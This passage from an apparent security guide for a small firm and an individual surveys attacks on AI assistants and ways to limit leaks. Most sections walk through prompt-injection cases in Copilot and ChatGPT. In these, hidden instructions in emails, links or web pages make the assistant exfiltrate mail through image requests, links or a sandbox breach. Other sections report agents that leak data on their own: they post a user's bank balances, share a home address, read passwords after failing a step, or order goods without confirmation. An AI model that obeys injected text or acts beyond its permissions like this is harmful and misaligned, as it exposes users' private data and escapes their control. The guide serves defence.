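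The attack then had to get the data past two more barriers. Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but Microsoft had overlooked a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams address that would forward requests to any other site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, the text given to the model. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

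The SearchLeak attack, published in June 2026, required the victim to click one link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that Copilot's search page accepted a question as part of a web address and treated that text as instructions. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link. ThaiCERT warns in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that tools that screen links for fraud might not catch it, because the link led to a real Microsoft site.

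Copilot neutralised images in its answers only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the text as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the browser trusted. Bing's image search then fetched the picture from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen text. Taler's demonstration stole an email's subject line, which would expose any sign-in code it contained.

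CoSnitch, published two months later, appears to have affected the consumer version of Copilot. Researchers at Varonis, the security company that also found SearchLeak, repeatedly asked Copilot why it had refused their requests and used its explanations to work out its defences. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that they ended up with a link that ran their instructions as soon as someone clicked it. They also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's saved memory. Those instructions would remain after the user changed their password or signed out of every session.

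Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three more zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. He works for Cato Networks, which bought the company behind EchoLeak. In each attack, an email waited unread until the employee asked Copilot a work question and its search retrieved the message. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three ways out:

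- Copilot put private text in the address of an image, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with private text in it, and Microsoft's own background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server. Copilot runs such programs in a *sandbox*, an environment that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction.

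| Attack | Entry | Data in reach | Way out | Fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email, no click | Anything in Copilot's input | Image request passed on by a Teams address | In place by June 2025 | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Click on a Microsoft link | Mail, calendar, shared and personal work files | Image request passed on by Bing | In place by June 2026 | None reported |
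| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Click on a Microsoft link, or a summary of a hostile page | Chats, plus Gmail, Drive and Calendar if connected | Message to the attacker's server | Mid-August 2026, eight months after the report | Varonis found none |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Unread email, no click | Work mail, chats and files | Bing image request, link in a saved file, or program | 15 November, 11 November and 17 September 2026 respectively | Cato knows of none |

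Researchers found the three ReLeak flaws, reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and published after Microsoft had fixed them. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) could suggest that criminals were responsible. No victims are known, but that is only moderately reassuring, because a firm would see few signs of an attack that hides its own email and sends data through Microsoft's servers.

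Microsoft mostly blocked individual routes for sending data out. It had patched SearchLeak's route through Bing by June, and a few weeks later the Cato team reported another route. Two of the ReLeak attacks used Copilot's new ability to create files and run programs. Faisal quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### An attack through Gmail

Other companies' assistants have had the same weakness. In September 2025 the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which reads many sources and writes a report. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. When the account's owner asked for research based on the inbox, the agent read the message, collected personal details from other emails, and opened a web address containing those details.

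The agent opened the address from OpenAI's servers, not from the user's computer. A firm that monitored its own network wouldn't have seen the leak, and blocking images in the browser wouldn't have helped. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it. To stop this kind of leak, the provider has to control which addresses its agent can open, so a customer should ask about that before connecting a mailbox.

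### Disclosure without an attacker

In October 2026 the technology investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agent was a Grok Bot, made by Elon Musk's AI company. Its "monthly financial audit" listed Mac's credit card payments and the cost of drains for a home gym. When he complained, the agent apologised and offered to delete the post, but by then colleagues could have read or copied it.

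Reports give two explanations for the leak. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) says that it happened after several agents shared one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026) says that the agent confused the names of two chats. Both could be right, since the shared computer would explain how one agent could reach both the bank data and the work chat, and the confused names would explain why it chose the wrong chat. No outsider was involved, so a filter for hostile emails would not have helped, but using separate agents on separate machines for banking and work would have.

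Such arrangements are no longer rare. That same month, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected customers' personal agents inside the customers' accounts.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent gave his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file while reviewing code. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer, including working passwords, and leaked them. When an agent fails at a step, it often tries another way to finish the task, which may involve data that the user never meant it to read.

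The firm could easily have a similar accident. If the director asks an assistant to post the March rota to all staff, the assistant might find an email explaining why Daniel is away and add "back operation" beside his name. The director is allowed to read the email and post the rota, but the assistant should not have copied the reason from one to the other.

Researchers often describe this problem using *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that the setting in which someone shares information creates expectations about how it will be used. A fact can be appropriate in an email to a manager but not on a rota. *PrivacyLens*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), tested whether models follow such expectations when they act. It gave them a user's request and the records they had already looked up, then examined the message they wrote. Even when told to protect privacy,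 GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%.

The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether sharing a particular fact would be acceptable. They could often recognise a bad disclosure when asked and still make it while writing an email. A firm should therefore test an assistant on finished messages, because its answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to its behaviour.

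Both models are old, and current ones probably do better. In 2025, Lan, Inan and colleagues showed in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* that further training can help. They trained models on about 700 invented examples, rewarding them for completing the task and leaving out what the recipient shouldn't see. Inappropriate disclosures fell substantially, including on PrivacyLens, and the models did the tasks about as well as before. But a model trained this way still can't take into account Daniel's request that the office manager keep his operation quiet unless that request is in the text it's given.

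### Detection filters and more resistant models

A detection filter is a separate program that checks incoming text for injected instructions before the assistant's model reads it. It is cheap and doesn't change how people work, but the EchoLeak email and all three ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's filter.

Published success rates for such defences are often far too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including detection filters, special instructions and extra training. The original evaluations of most of these defences found that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence by trying many versions and keeping those that worked best. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

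Repeated attempts can defeat even an accurate filter. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 100 different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, assuming the filter's mistakes are independent. False alarms are also a problem. If the firm receives 2,000 outside emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the assistant will miss 20 legitimate messages every day.

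Companies also train the assistant's model to ignore injected instructions. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported tests of its browser assistant on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. The protections included asking the user before risky actions and blocking the assistant from some categories of site, such as financial services, so the assistant could do less.

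Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about 1% of the time. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic said 1% was still a meaningful risk. An assistant that reads thousands of pages and messages for thousands of users will encounter many attacks.

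The firm should use these protections because they stop careless attackers and cost little. But when it decides what to connect, it should not assume they will always work.

### Blocking links, images and other exits

The assistant's software can block the routes for sending data out even if it doesn't recognise an attack. It can refuse to load images from the web, show links as plain text with the full address visible, and give programs written by the model no network connection. An injected instruction may still change the model's answer, but the answer goes only to the user's screen.

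This causes very little inconvenience when employees ask about old projects. They lose pictures inside answers and have to copy an address to visit it. The firm can still allow links to its own mail server, so people can check the original emails.

A list of approved sites may not stop data from leaving if one of those sites will contact any other address on request. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used an approved Microsoft site that did this. Taler therefore advises checking whether a site on the list fetches addresses supplied by others. A short list of specific pages on the firm's own servers is safer than approving everything under a large company's name. Taler also recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it, because SearchLeak worked in the moment before Copilot cleaned the finished text.

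A block can also fail because of a software fault. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs programs, but researchers got through it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A firm that doesn't need its mail assistant to run programs should turn that feature off, if the provider allows it.

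Blocking exits interferes much more with the work of an assistant that needs the web. If Ines asks hers to compare train times with the dates in a friend's email, it has to open outside sites. The safest arrangement is for the assistant to find the dates and for Ines to type them into a separate browser assistant that can't reach her mailbox. This takes her a few seconds, and the browser assistant gets nothing else from the email.

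### Read-only access and narrower searches

Read-only access protects less than it seems to, because the Copilot attacks used images, links, files and programs, and none needed permission to send email. Removing the permission to send, post and delete is still worthwhile. It prevents accidents like Mac's and stops an injected instruction from forwarding an email directly, but a person then has to do the final step.

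The firm can also limit what the assistant reads. If its search skips sign-in codes and password resets, an attack like SearchLeak can't collect them. If it skips mail from senders who have never dealt with the firm, a stranger's email can't get into the model's input through an ordinary search. Employees would then have to look through new enquiries themselves, and the sender filter still wouldn't stop a malicious message sent from a client's hacked account.

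*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends access controls based on *provenance*, meaning where a piece of text came from. Software could apply this by labeling each email as internal or external. The model could send messages while its input contained only internal emails. Once an external email entered, the software would disable every action that could send data out until the conversation ended. Employees at the firm would run into this restriction often, because many of their project questions involve clients.

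### Asking before sending

An approval step shows the user an action before the assistant takes it. If the user checks carefully, this can stop both an injected request to forward payroll mail and an accidental post.

The software should show the user the full text, the attachments and the actual recipients, taken from the message it is about to send. If the user instead approves a summary written by the model, an injected instruction could make that summary misleading. A summary such as "Post the monthly update" would not have warned Mac about his bank balances, and a display name such as "Team" might not show that a channel includes everyone at the company.

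Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) describes Grok Bot as stopping for approval before it sends or publishes anything. That description was published two weeks after Mac's leak became public, so it doesn't establish whether the agent had this step when it posted his balances, or whether he approved the post without noticing the problem. InternetUA describes a shopping agent that placed an order without the usual confirmation, although its user had asked only for suggestions to replace a swimsuit she had returned. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to block each message until a person approves it.

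Approval stops being useful when people get too many requests to read carefully. If each of the firm's 40 employees gets ten requests a day and approves one of them without reading it, 40 actions a day go unchecked. The firm should let agents save drafts without approval and require it only for actions that send information to someone new or outside the firm, change sharing settings, or delete records.

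Users are also asked to approve only what the software treats as an action. No one would have seen a permission request during EchoLeak, because loading an image didn't count as sending data. Features that can send data out automatically, without asking the user, therefore have to be blocked from doing so.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A stronger design keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built one called CaMeL and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the bookkeeper asks for the latest harbour invoice to go to the address in the surveyor's last email. The system works like this:

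1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that finds the surveyor's email, extracts an address, finds the invoice and sends it.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't search, send or open anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending, the software applies fixed rules. One might allow an invoice to go to an address already in the firm's contacts and require approval for any other address.

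If the surveyor's email also contains an instruction to attach the payroll file, the reading model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the program. It could still return a thief's address instead of the surveyor's, so the check before sending is necessary.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. A system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens, so each task cost more. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, people go back to approving everything.

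For sending and posting, a loss of seven percentage points is reasonable. But the guarantee covers only actions that break the rules. A hostile email can still put a false bank account number into a summary, and the bookkeeper may pay money into that account. The design also handles some requests badly, such as "Do whatever the client asks in this email." The system can't turn that request into a fixed program before reading the email, and letting the email decide the steps would bring back the original problem.

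Most small firms will have to wait for a supplier to offer such a system, but they can already set up a cruder separation, with one assistant that reads mail but has no web access or permission to send, and another that browses but can't read mail. The assistants need separate saved memories, folders and computers, because text could otherwise pass between them unnoticed.

### Setting up the firm's assistants and Ines's

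The firm should begin by connecting the assistant to the project index, without letting it load outside images, open web addresses or send messages. An employee who needs to email an answer can paste it into a message. If the firm later connects individual mailboxes, it should let the assistant draft messages but not send them. It should also keep payroll and personnel mail out of any account connected to an agent that posts to staff channels.

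A firm can use a harmless test to find out whether its assistant can send data out. An administrator puts a small picture on a web server that the firm controls, asks the assistant to include it in an answer, and checks the server's log. If the log shows a request, the assistant has a way to send data out. The administrator should repeat the test with a link in a saved document and with a program that tries to contact the server, and run all the tests again whenever the provider adds a feature.

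The firm needs a different test for accidental disclosure. It can invent an employee with a private medical appointment, ask the assistant to write 100 rotas, client updates and staff notices that mention her absence, and count how many give the reason. If even one does, the firm should keep the reason out of what the assistant can read, because a stricter instruction would make the mistake rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

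Ines should not connect her bank account to any agent that can post or send messages. She should turn off her writing assistant's web access while it searches her mail. She should also check the assistant's saved memories occasionally, especially after it has summarised an unfamiliar page, and delete any she doesn't recognise.

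## Protecting indexes, logs and account credentials

A thief who copies the firm's stored data doesn't have to trick an assistant or extract anything from a model. The firm should start by listing what it has stored besides the model itself:

| Item | What a thief would get | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox export | Everyone's mail, with attachments, drafts and the passwords that the firm later filtered out | Encryption, if the firm used it |
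| Training file | Selected and cleaned messages | How much the firm left out |
| Index | Project mail as text, plus embeddings | How much the firm left out |
| Chat logs | Employees' questions, the answers, and passages from the emails behind them | How long the firm or provider keeps them |
| Saved memories | Short notes about people's health, families or plans | How many notes the assistant has saved |
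| Access token | Current mail, new mail as it arrives, and sometimes the ability to send | Its permissions, and how soon it expires or someone revokes it |

A thief gains the most from a token that covers every mailbox. They can copy all 400,000 emails and read new ones as they arrive. They can also ask other services to reset an employee's password and take the reset link from the mailbox, which gives them access to accounts unrelated to the assistant. A token for one employee gives access only to that person's mail, about 10,000 messages on average.

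The mailbox export comes next, since it contains everything the firm deliberately left out of the index. It is also the easiest to delete, because nobody needs it once the index works. Chat logs are much smaller but can still be sensitive, because people ask an assistant things they would never write to a colleague.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Some firms keep their documents on their own servers and send only the embeddings to an outside database, on the assumption that nobody can read a list of numbers. *Embedding inversion* recovers text from those numbers. The attacker first runs millions of ordinary web passages through the embedding model, which is often a public service, and trains a small language model to predict each passage from its embedding. The attack on a stolen embedding then goes like this:

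1. The trained model writes a first guess. For the office manager's email, this might be "Daniel is having surgery in March".
2. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess.
3. A second model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer, perhaps changing "surgery" to "a back operation".
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings stop getting closer.

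Morris and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, and in their best test it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested it on two newer commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older open one. The tests used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five corrections. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

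| Kind of text | GTR-base | Mistral's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about health | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General requests to a chatbot | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Computer code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These figures are far below 92%, but the texts and settings differed, so newer embedding models aren't necessarily safer. More corrections or a wider search might have recovered more. But many health requests open with the same words, such as "What are the symptoms of", which the attack might have guessed without any embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test this, or measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

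The firm's emails are much longer than these texts, at about 300 tokens each. Longer passages should be harder to recover word for word, because an embedding has the same number of values however much text it represents. But an inexact reconstruction such as "Daniel's spinal surgery is in mid-March" would still reveal his secret, even though these tests would count it as a failure.

The attack takes little compute. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five GPUs, and an attacker can then reuse them on any index built with the same embedding model.

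Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model and then learns a simple conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text skips that training by using an ordinary language model to propose sentences. It learns the conversion during the attack by sending these guesses to the victim's embedding model.

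Both methods still have to query that model, but running a private one gives a firm only weak protection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an inversion method for attackers who can't query the target model or collect many pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) goes further with vec2vec, which needs neither the original embedding model nor any matching pairs. It relies on the idea that different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns. Vec2vec matches the overall shape of a stolen collection to that of a model the attacker knows, much as someone could identify many towns on an unlabelled map by laying it over a labelled one. It produces translated embeddings, so the attacker still needs an inversion tool to recover the text, and errors in the translation will carry over into the result.

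Disguising the embeddings doesn't help much either. One proposal multiplies them all by a secret number. If an embedding is (3, 4) and the secret number is 7, the database stores (21, 28). But search usually depends only on an embedding's direction, so a thief can divide each embedding by its length. This turns both versions into (0.6, 0.8) and removes the secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) therefore concludes that scaling has no effect in practice. Adding random noise distorts what an attacker recovers, but also the distances that search depends on. The firm should give embeddings the same access controls and deletion dates as the emails they came from.

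### Stolen access tokens

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens held by the software company Salesloft to copy data from hundreds of companies. Businesses put Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, on their websites, and the tokens connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to the law firm MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

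Google's investigators describe the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, including user details and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Customers often paste passwords and keys into support requests, so a thief who steals those requests can get into much more valuable systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

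On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but didn't mention that tokens had already been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who didn't use Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had used tokens for a separate feature, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as stolen. A customer who did only what the first notice asked would have left the mail connection open for another eight days.

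A theft disclosed in April 2026 started with an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites. The employee used a work account to sign up for Context AI's office product, whose AI agents could act in a user's other accounts, and chose "Allow All" on the permissions screen. Context AI says in its *Security Update* (2026) that an intruder broke into its cloud systems in March and probably took some users' tokens. The intruder then used one of the tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached systems holding customers' settings, which can include passwords and keys.

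Vercel encrypts those settings, but its systems would decrypt most of them for anyone with enough access, which the attacker had. Settings that customers had marked "sensitive" can't be read back this way. Vercel hasn't said how many customers were affected, only that they were a limited subset plus a small number it found later. It warned that the theft from Context AI might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

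Context AI detected the break-in in March, hired investigators and shut down the systems involved. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. Shutting down a server doesn't disable tokens already copied from it, because the mail service accepts a token until it expires or someone revokes it. A firm can't rely on a supplier to revoke tokens in time, so it should revoke them itself as soon as it hears of a break-in.

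Credentials can also leak through the software that connects an assistant to its models. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that many developers use to make this connection. According to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the code affected over 2,500 organisations and exposed credentials and keys. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

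The break-in at Mercor is well established, but it is less certain what the thieves took. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that they obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. According to The Record, a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and a company spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about it. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate such claims.

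### Databases left open to anyone

Many of the largest exposures involved no break-in. In January 2025 the security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's servers were reachable from the internet and within minutes found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Anyone who found the database could have read it and run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not count the users affected or report whether anyone else had found the database first.

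Small companies that resell access to the well-known models have exposed far more. Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It stored its data in Firebase, a Google service for app developers, with settings that let almost anyone register as a valid user and read everyone's files. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including requests for help writing suicide notes. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the researcher found the same fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps.

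Bondu, which makes a talking AI toy, had a similar problem. Anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 records of children's conversations with the toy, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Both companies' systems checked that a visitor had signed in but not whether the records belonged to that visitor.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, another reseller, had left 17.6 million files in public cloud storage. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same total. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included documents that people had apparently uploaded for private analysis and more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Some logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support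 chatbot, so the people in them may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files.

The absence of evidence of theft is only mildly reassuring in these cases, because a company that forgot to set a password may not have kept access logs either. The number of records exposed is also different from the number stolen. The Drift thefts affected far fewer accounts than the Chat & Ask AI fault, but the Drift attackers definitely took data and searched it for passwords.

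### Keeping less

Deleting old records limits how much a thief can take, even by a method the firm hasn't thought of. If employees ask 400 questions a day, a thief who copies the logs gets about 12,000 conversations if the firm deletes them after 30 days, and about 438,000 if it has kept them for three years. A busy service can still have a lot to steal even if it keeps logs only briefly. When Wiz found DeepSeek's open database in January, the logs in it went back only to the 6th of that month.

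But investigators need some records. Vercel found more victims by checking its logs to see who had read which settings. Larsen and colleagues point out that the Drift thieves deleted traces of their searches from Salesforce, but that the logs survived. The firm can meet both needs by deleting the text of questions and answers after 30 days and keeping a simpler record for a year, with the time, the account and the ID of each retrieved email. It should store this record where the assistant's own account can't change it. The simpler record doesn't show why someone searched, so some leaks will be harder to explain.

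The firm has to apply the same deletion dates to backups. Otherwise, a thief who finds an old backup gets data the firm thought it had deleted.

### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

An access token typically works for about an hour. So that users don't have to keep signing in, the mail service also issues a *refresh token*, which software can use for weeks or months to get new access tokens. The Drift thieves stole both kinds, so the short life of the access tokens gave customers little protection. The firm should ask how long refresh tokens last and set connections to expire if nobody uses them. It could also require employees to reapprove the connection every 30 days. This would take each employee about a minute a month, and it would shut out a thief who took a token from an inactive account.

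Two-step sign-in doesn't stop token theft. The user has already completed both steps by the time the mail service issues the token, and the service usually doesn't require them again. Two-step sign-in is still worth having because it makes stolen passwords much less useful.

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a token, but mail permissions are often coarse, so an app allowed to read some messages can usually read them all. To limit this access, the firm can put project mail in a shared mailbox and connect the assistant only to that. Some services also accept a token only from particular internet addresses. If the assistant always runs on the same servers, this makes a copied token useless elsewhere.

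These protections don't help if employees can connect any app they like. By default, users can allow an app to access their mailbox, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Heaton (2026), *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*. An administrator can instead let users connect only apps from verified publishers that ask for low-risk permissions, and name someone to decide on other requests. Heaton warns against blocking everything, because people then forward work mail to personal accounts, where the firm can't see it.

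Each assistant should have its own token. According to Heaton, Shane Mac's finance agent had read-only access to his bank accounts, but all his agents shared the same connections. Mac had connected his work Slack to another agent, so the finance agent could post his balances there.

### Encryption and separate keys

Disk encryption scrambles stored files so that someone who steals a laptop or a hard drive can't read them. It costs almost nothing, and Ines should certainly use it. It gives no protection once the computer is running and unlocked, because the software then decrypts whatever it needs. It would not have helped DeepSeek, whose running database accepted queries from anyone.

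If a firm encrypts each employee's chat logs with a separate key, a thief who gets one key can read only that person's logs. The firm has to store the keys apart from the data, preferably in a service that records every use, or an intruder who copies the whole server will get both. Separate keys also make deletion easier. When an employee leaves, the firm can destroy that person's key, which makes the logs in old backups unreadable without anyone having to find them.

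Separate keys work less well for the project index, which everyone has to search, but the firm can still use one key for project mail and another for payroll. The search software has to decrypt the embeddings in memory to compare them, so an intruder who controls the running server can read them there. Some techniques can search encrypted data, but they are much slower.

### Confidential computing

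*Confidential computing* is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. The processor also signs a report showing which program is running, and the customer's software checks it before sending any data. A firm that rents servers or uses a hosted assistant built this way has less need to trust the provider's staff, and is also protected against an intruder who has taken over the rest of the machine.

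Researchers have broken this protection on machines they could physically touch. In 2025 a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 device fitted between the processor and its memory. The device behaves normally when the computer starts, then redirects the processor to different parts of memory. The attack defeated protections made by Intel and AMD. TEE.fail, published the same year by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, works on newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It works because these systems encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone recording the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secret keys.

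TEE.fail describes an attack that recovered the keys Intel machines use to sign their reports. This is worse than reading one server's memory, because an attacker with such a key can run the service on an unprotected machine and send customers a report saying that it is protected. The paper also shows that the same approach can undermine the guarantees of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their products promise to stop.

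Confidential computing therefore helps against remote intruders and most of a provider's staff, but not against someone who can open the server. It also doesn't fix the failures behind the incidents above. A protected server would still have accepted the stolen Drift tokens, and a protected database without a password would still be open to everyone. A firm of 40 should count it in a provider's favour, but spend its own time on tokens and old files first.

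### Checklist for the firm

- List every app connected to the firm's mail, which Heaton reckons takes about ten minutes, and revoke any that nobody recognises or uses.
- Require approval before anyone connects a new app, and name the person who decides.
- Delete the mailbox export once the index works, along with copies in shared folders and backups.
- Try to open the index and the log database from a computer outside the office without signing in, then as an ordinary employee asking for someone else's records. Both attempts should fail.
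- Encrypt project mail and payroll with different keys, and keep the keys off the servers that hold the data.
- Delete the text of chats after 30 days and keep access records for a year.
- Wait a few days before installing updates to free software libraries, unless an update fixes a serious flaw, so that others have time to notice malicious code.
- If a supplier reports a break-in, revoke every token it holds, including those for features that it says are unaffected.

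### Checklist for Ines

- Turn on disk encryption for her laptop and her backup drive.
- Delete the social-media archive from her downloads folder once she has indexed it, and check whether a cloud backup has copied it.
- Look through the connected apps in her Google account every few months and remove those she no longer uses.
- Use a model provider's own app instead of a reseller's, so that one fewer company stores her chats.
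- Delete chats and saved memories about her friends when she has finished with them.

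## Keeping the model itself from being stolen

If the firm has tuned a model, the adapter is another file to protect. It is small enough for a thief to copy unnoticed, whereas the weights of a leading laboratory's model are hard to move in secret, so the two need different protections.

### How large the files are

Suppose the firm trained an adapter for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. An adapter's *rank* is the width of its two thin tables, and a common choice is 16. For each weight table it modifies, the adapter adds:

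rank × (inputs + outputs)

Llama 3 8B consists of 32 blocks with seven tables each. An adapter that covers all of them adds these weights to every block:

| Tables in one block | Inputs + outputs | Weights added at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 4,096 by 4,096 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Two of 4,096 by 1,024 | 5,120 | 163,840 |
| Three of 4,096 by 14,336 | 18,432 | 884,736 |

That makes 1,310,720 weights per block and about 42 million in all. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the adapter takes up 84 MB and the full model 16 GB. On a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy out the adapter in seven seconds and the full model in 21 minutes. A model with 1.8 trillion weights would take more than three days.

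An alarm for uploads above 1 GB would catch the full model but not the adapter, and one set at 50 MB would go off whenever someone sent a client a set of drawings. The firm will learn more from a log of who opened the adapter file than from watching its internet traffic.

Some firms merge the adapter into the base model and store only the 16 GB result. A thief who controls the server can still avoid moving all 16 GB. The base model is public, so the thief can subtract it from the merged model and send out only the difference, which compresses to about the size of the adapter.

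### Routes to the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal a model in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It wrote the report for laboratories with the most advanced models, but most of the routes are ordinary ones that also apply to the firm:

| Route | How it could happen at the firm | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
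| Stolen credentials | Someone tricks an administrator into giving up a password | Sign-in with a physical security key |
| Insider | An engineer copies the adapter before resigning | Few people with access, and a second person's approval for downloads |
| Software supplier | An update to a free library contains code that uploads files | Few programs on the server that holds the adapter |
| Misconfigured storage | A checkpoint remains in a shared or public folder | One storage place, and a regular search for stray copies |
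| Physical access | A thief takes a laptop with the adapter on it | Disk encryption, and no copies on laptops |

Strong protection on one route doesn't make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a system that is secure in every other way but has a second, less protected copy of the weights. The firm will probably have several such copies, including old checkpoints and copies engineers made for testing. Even at large laboratories, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

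Some attacks are cheaper or simpler than people expect. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes the break-in at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop:

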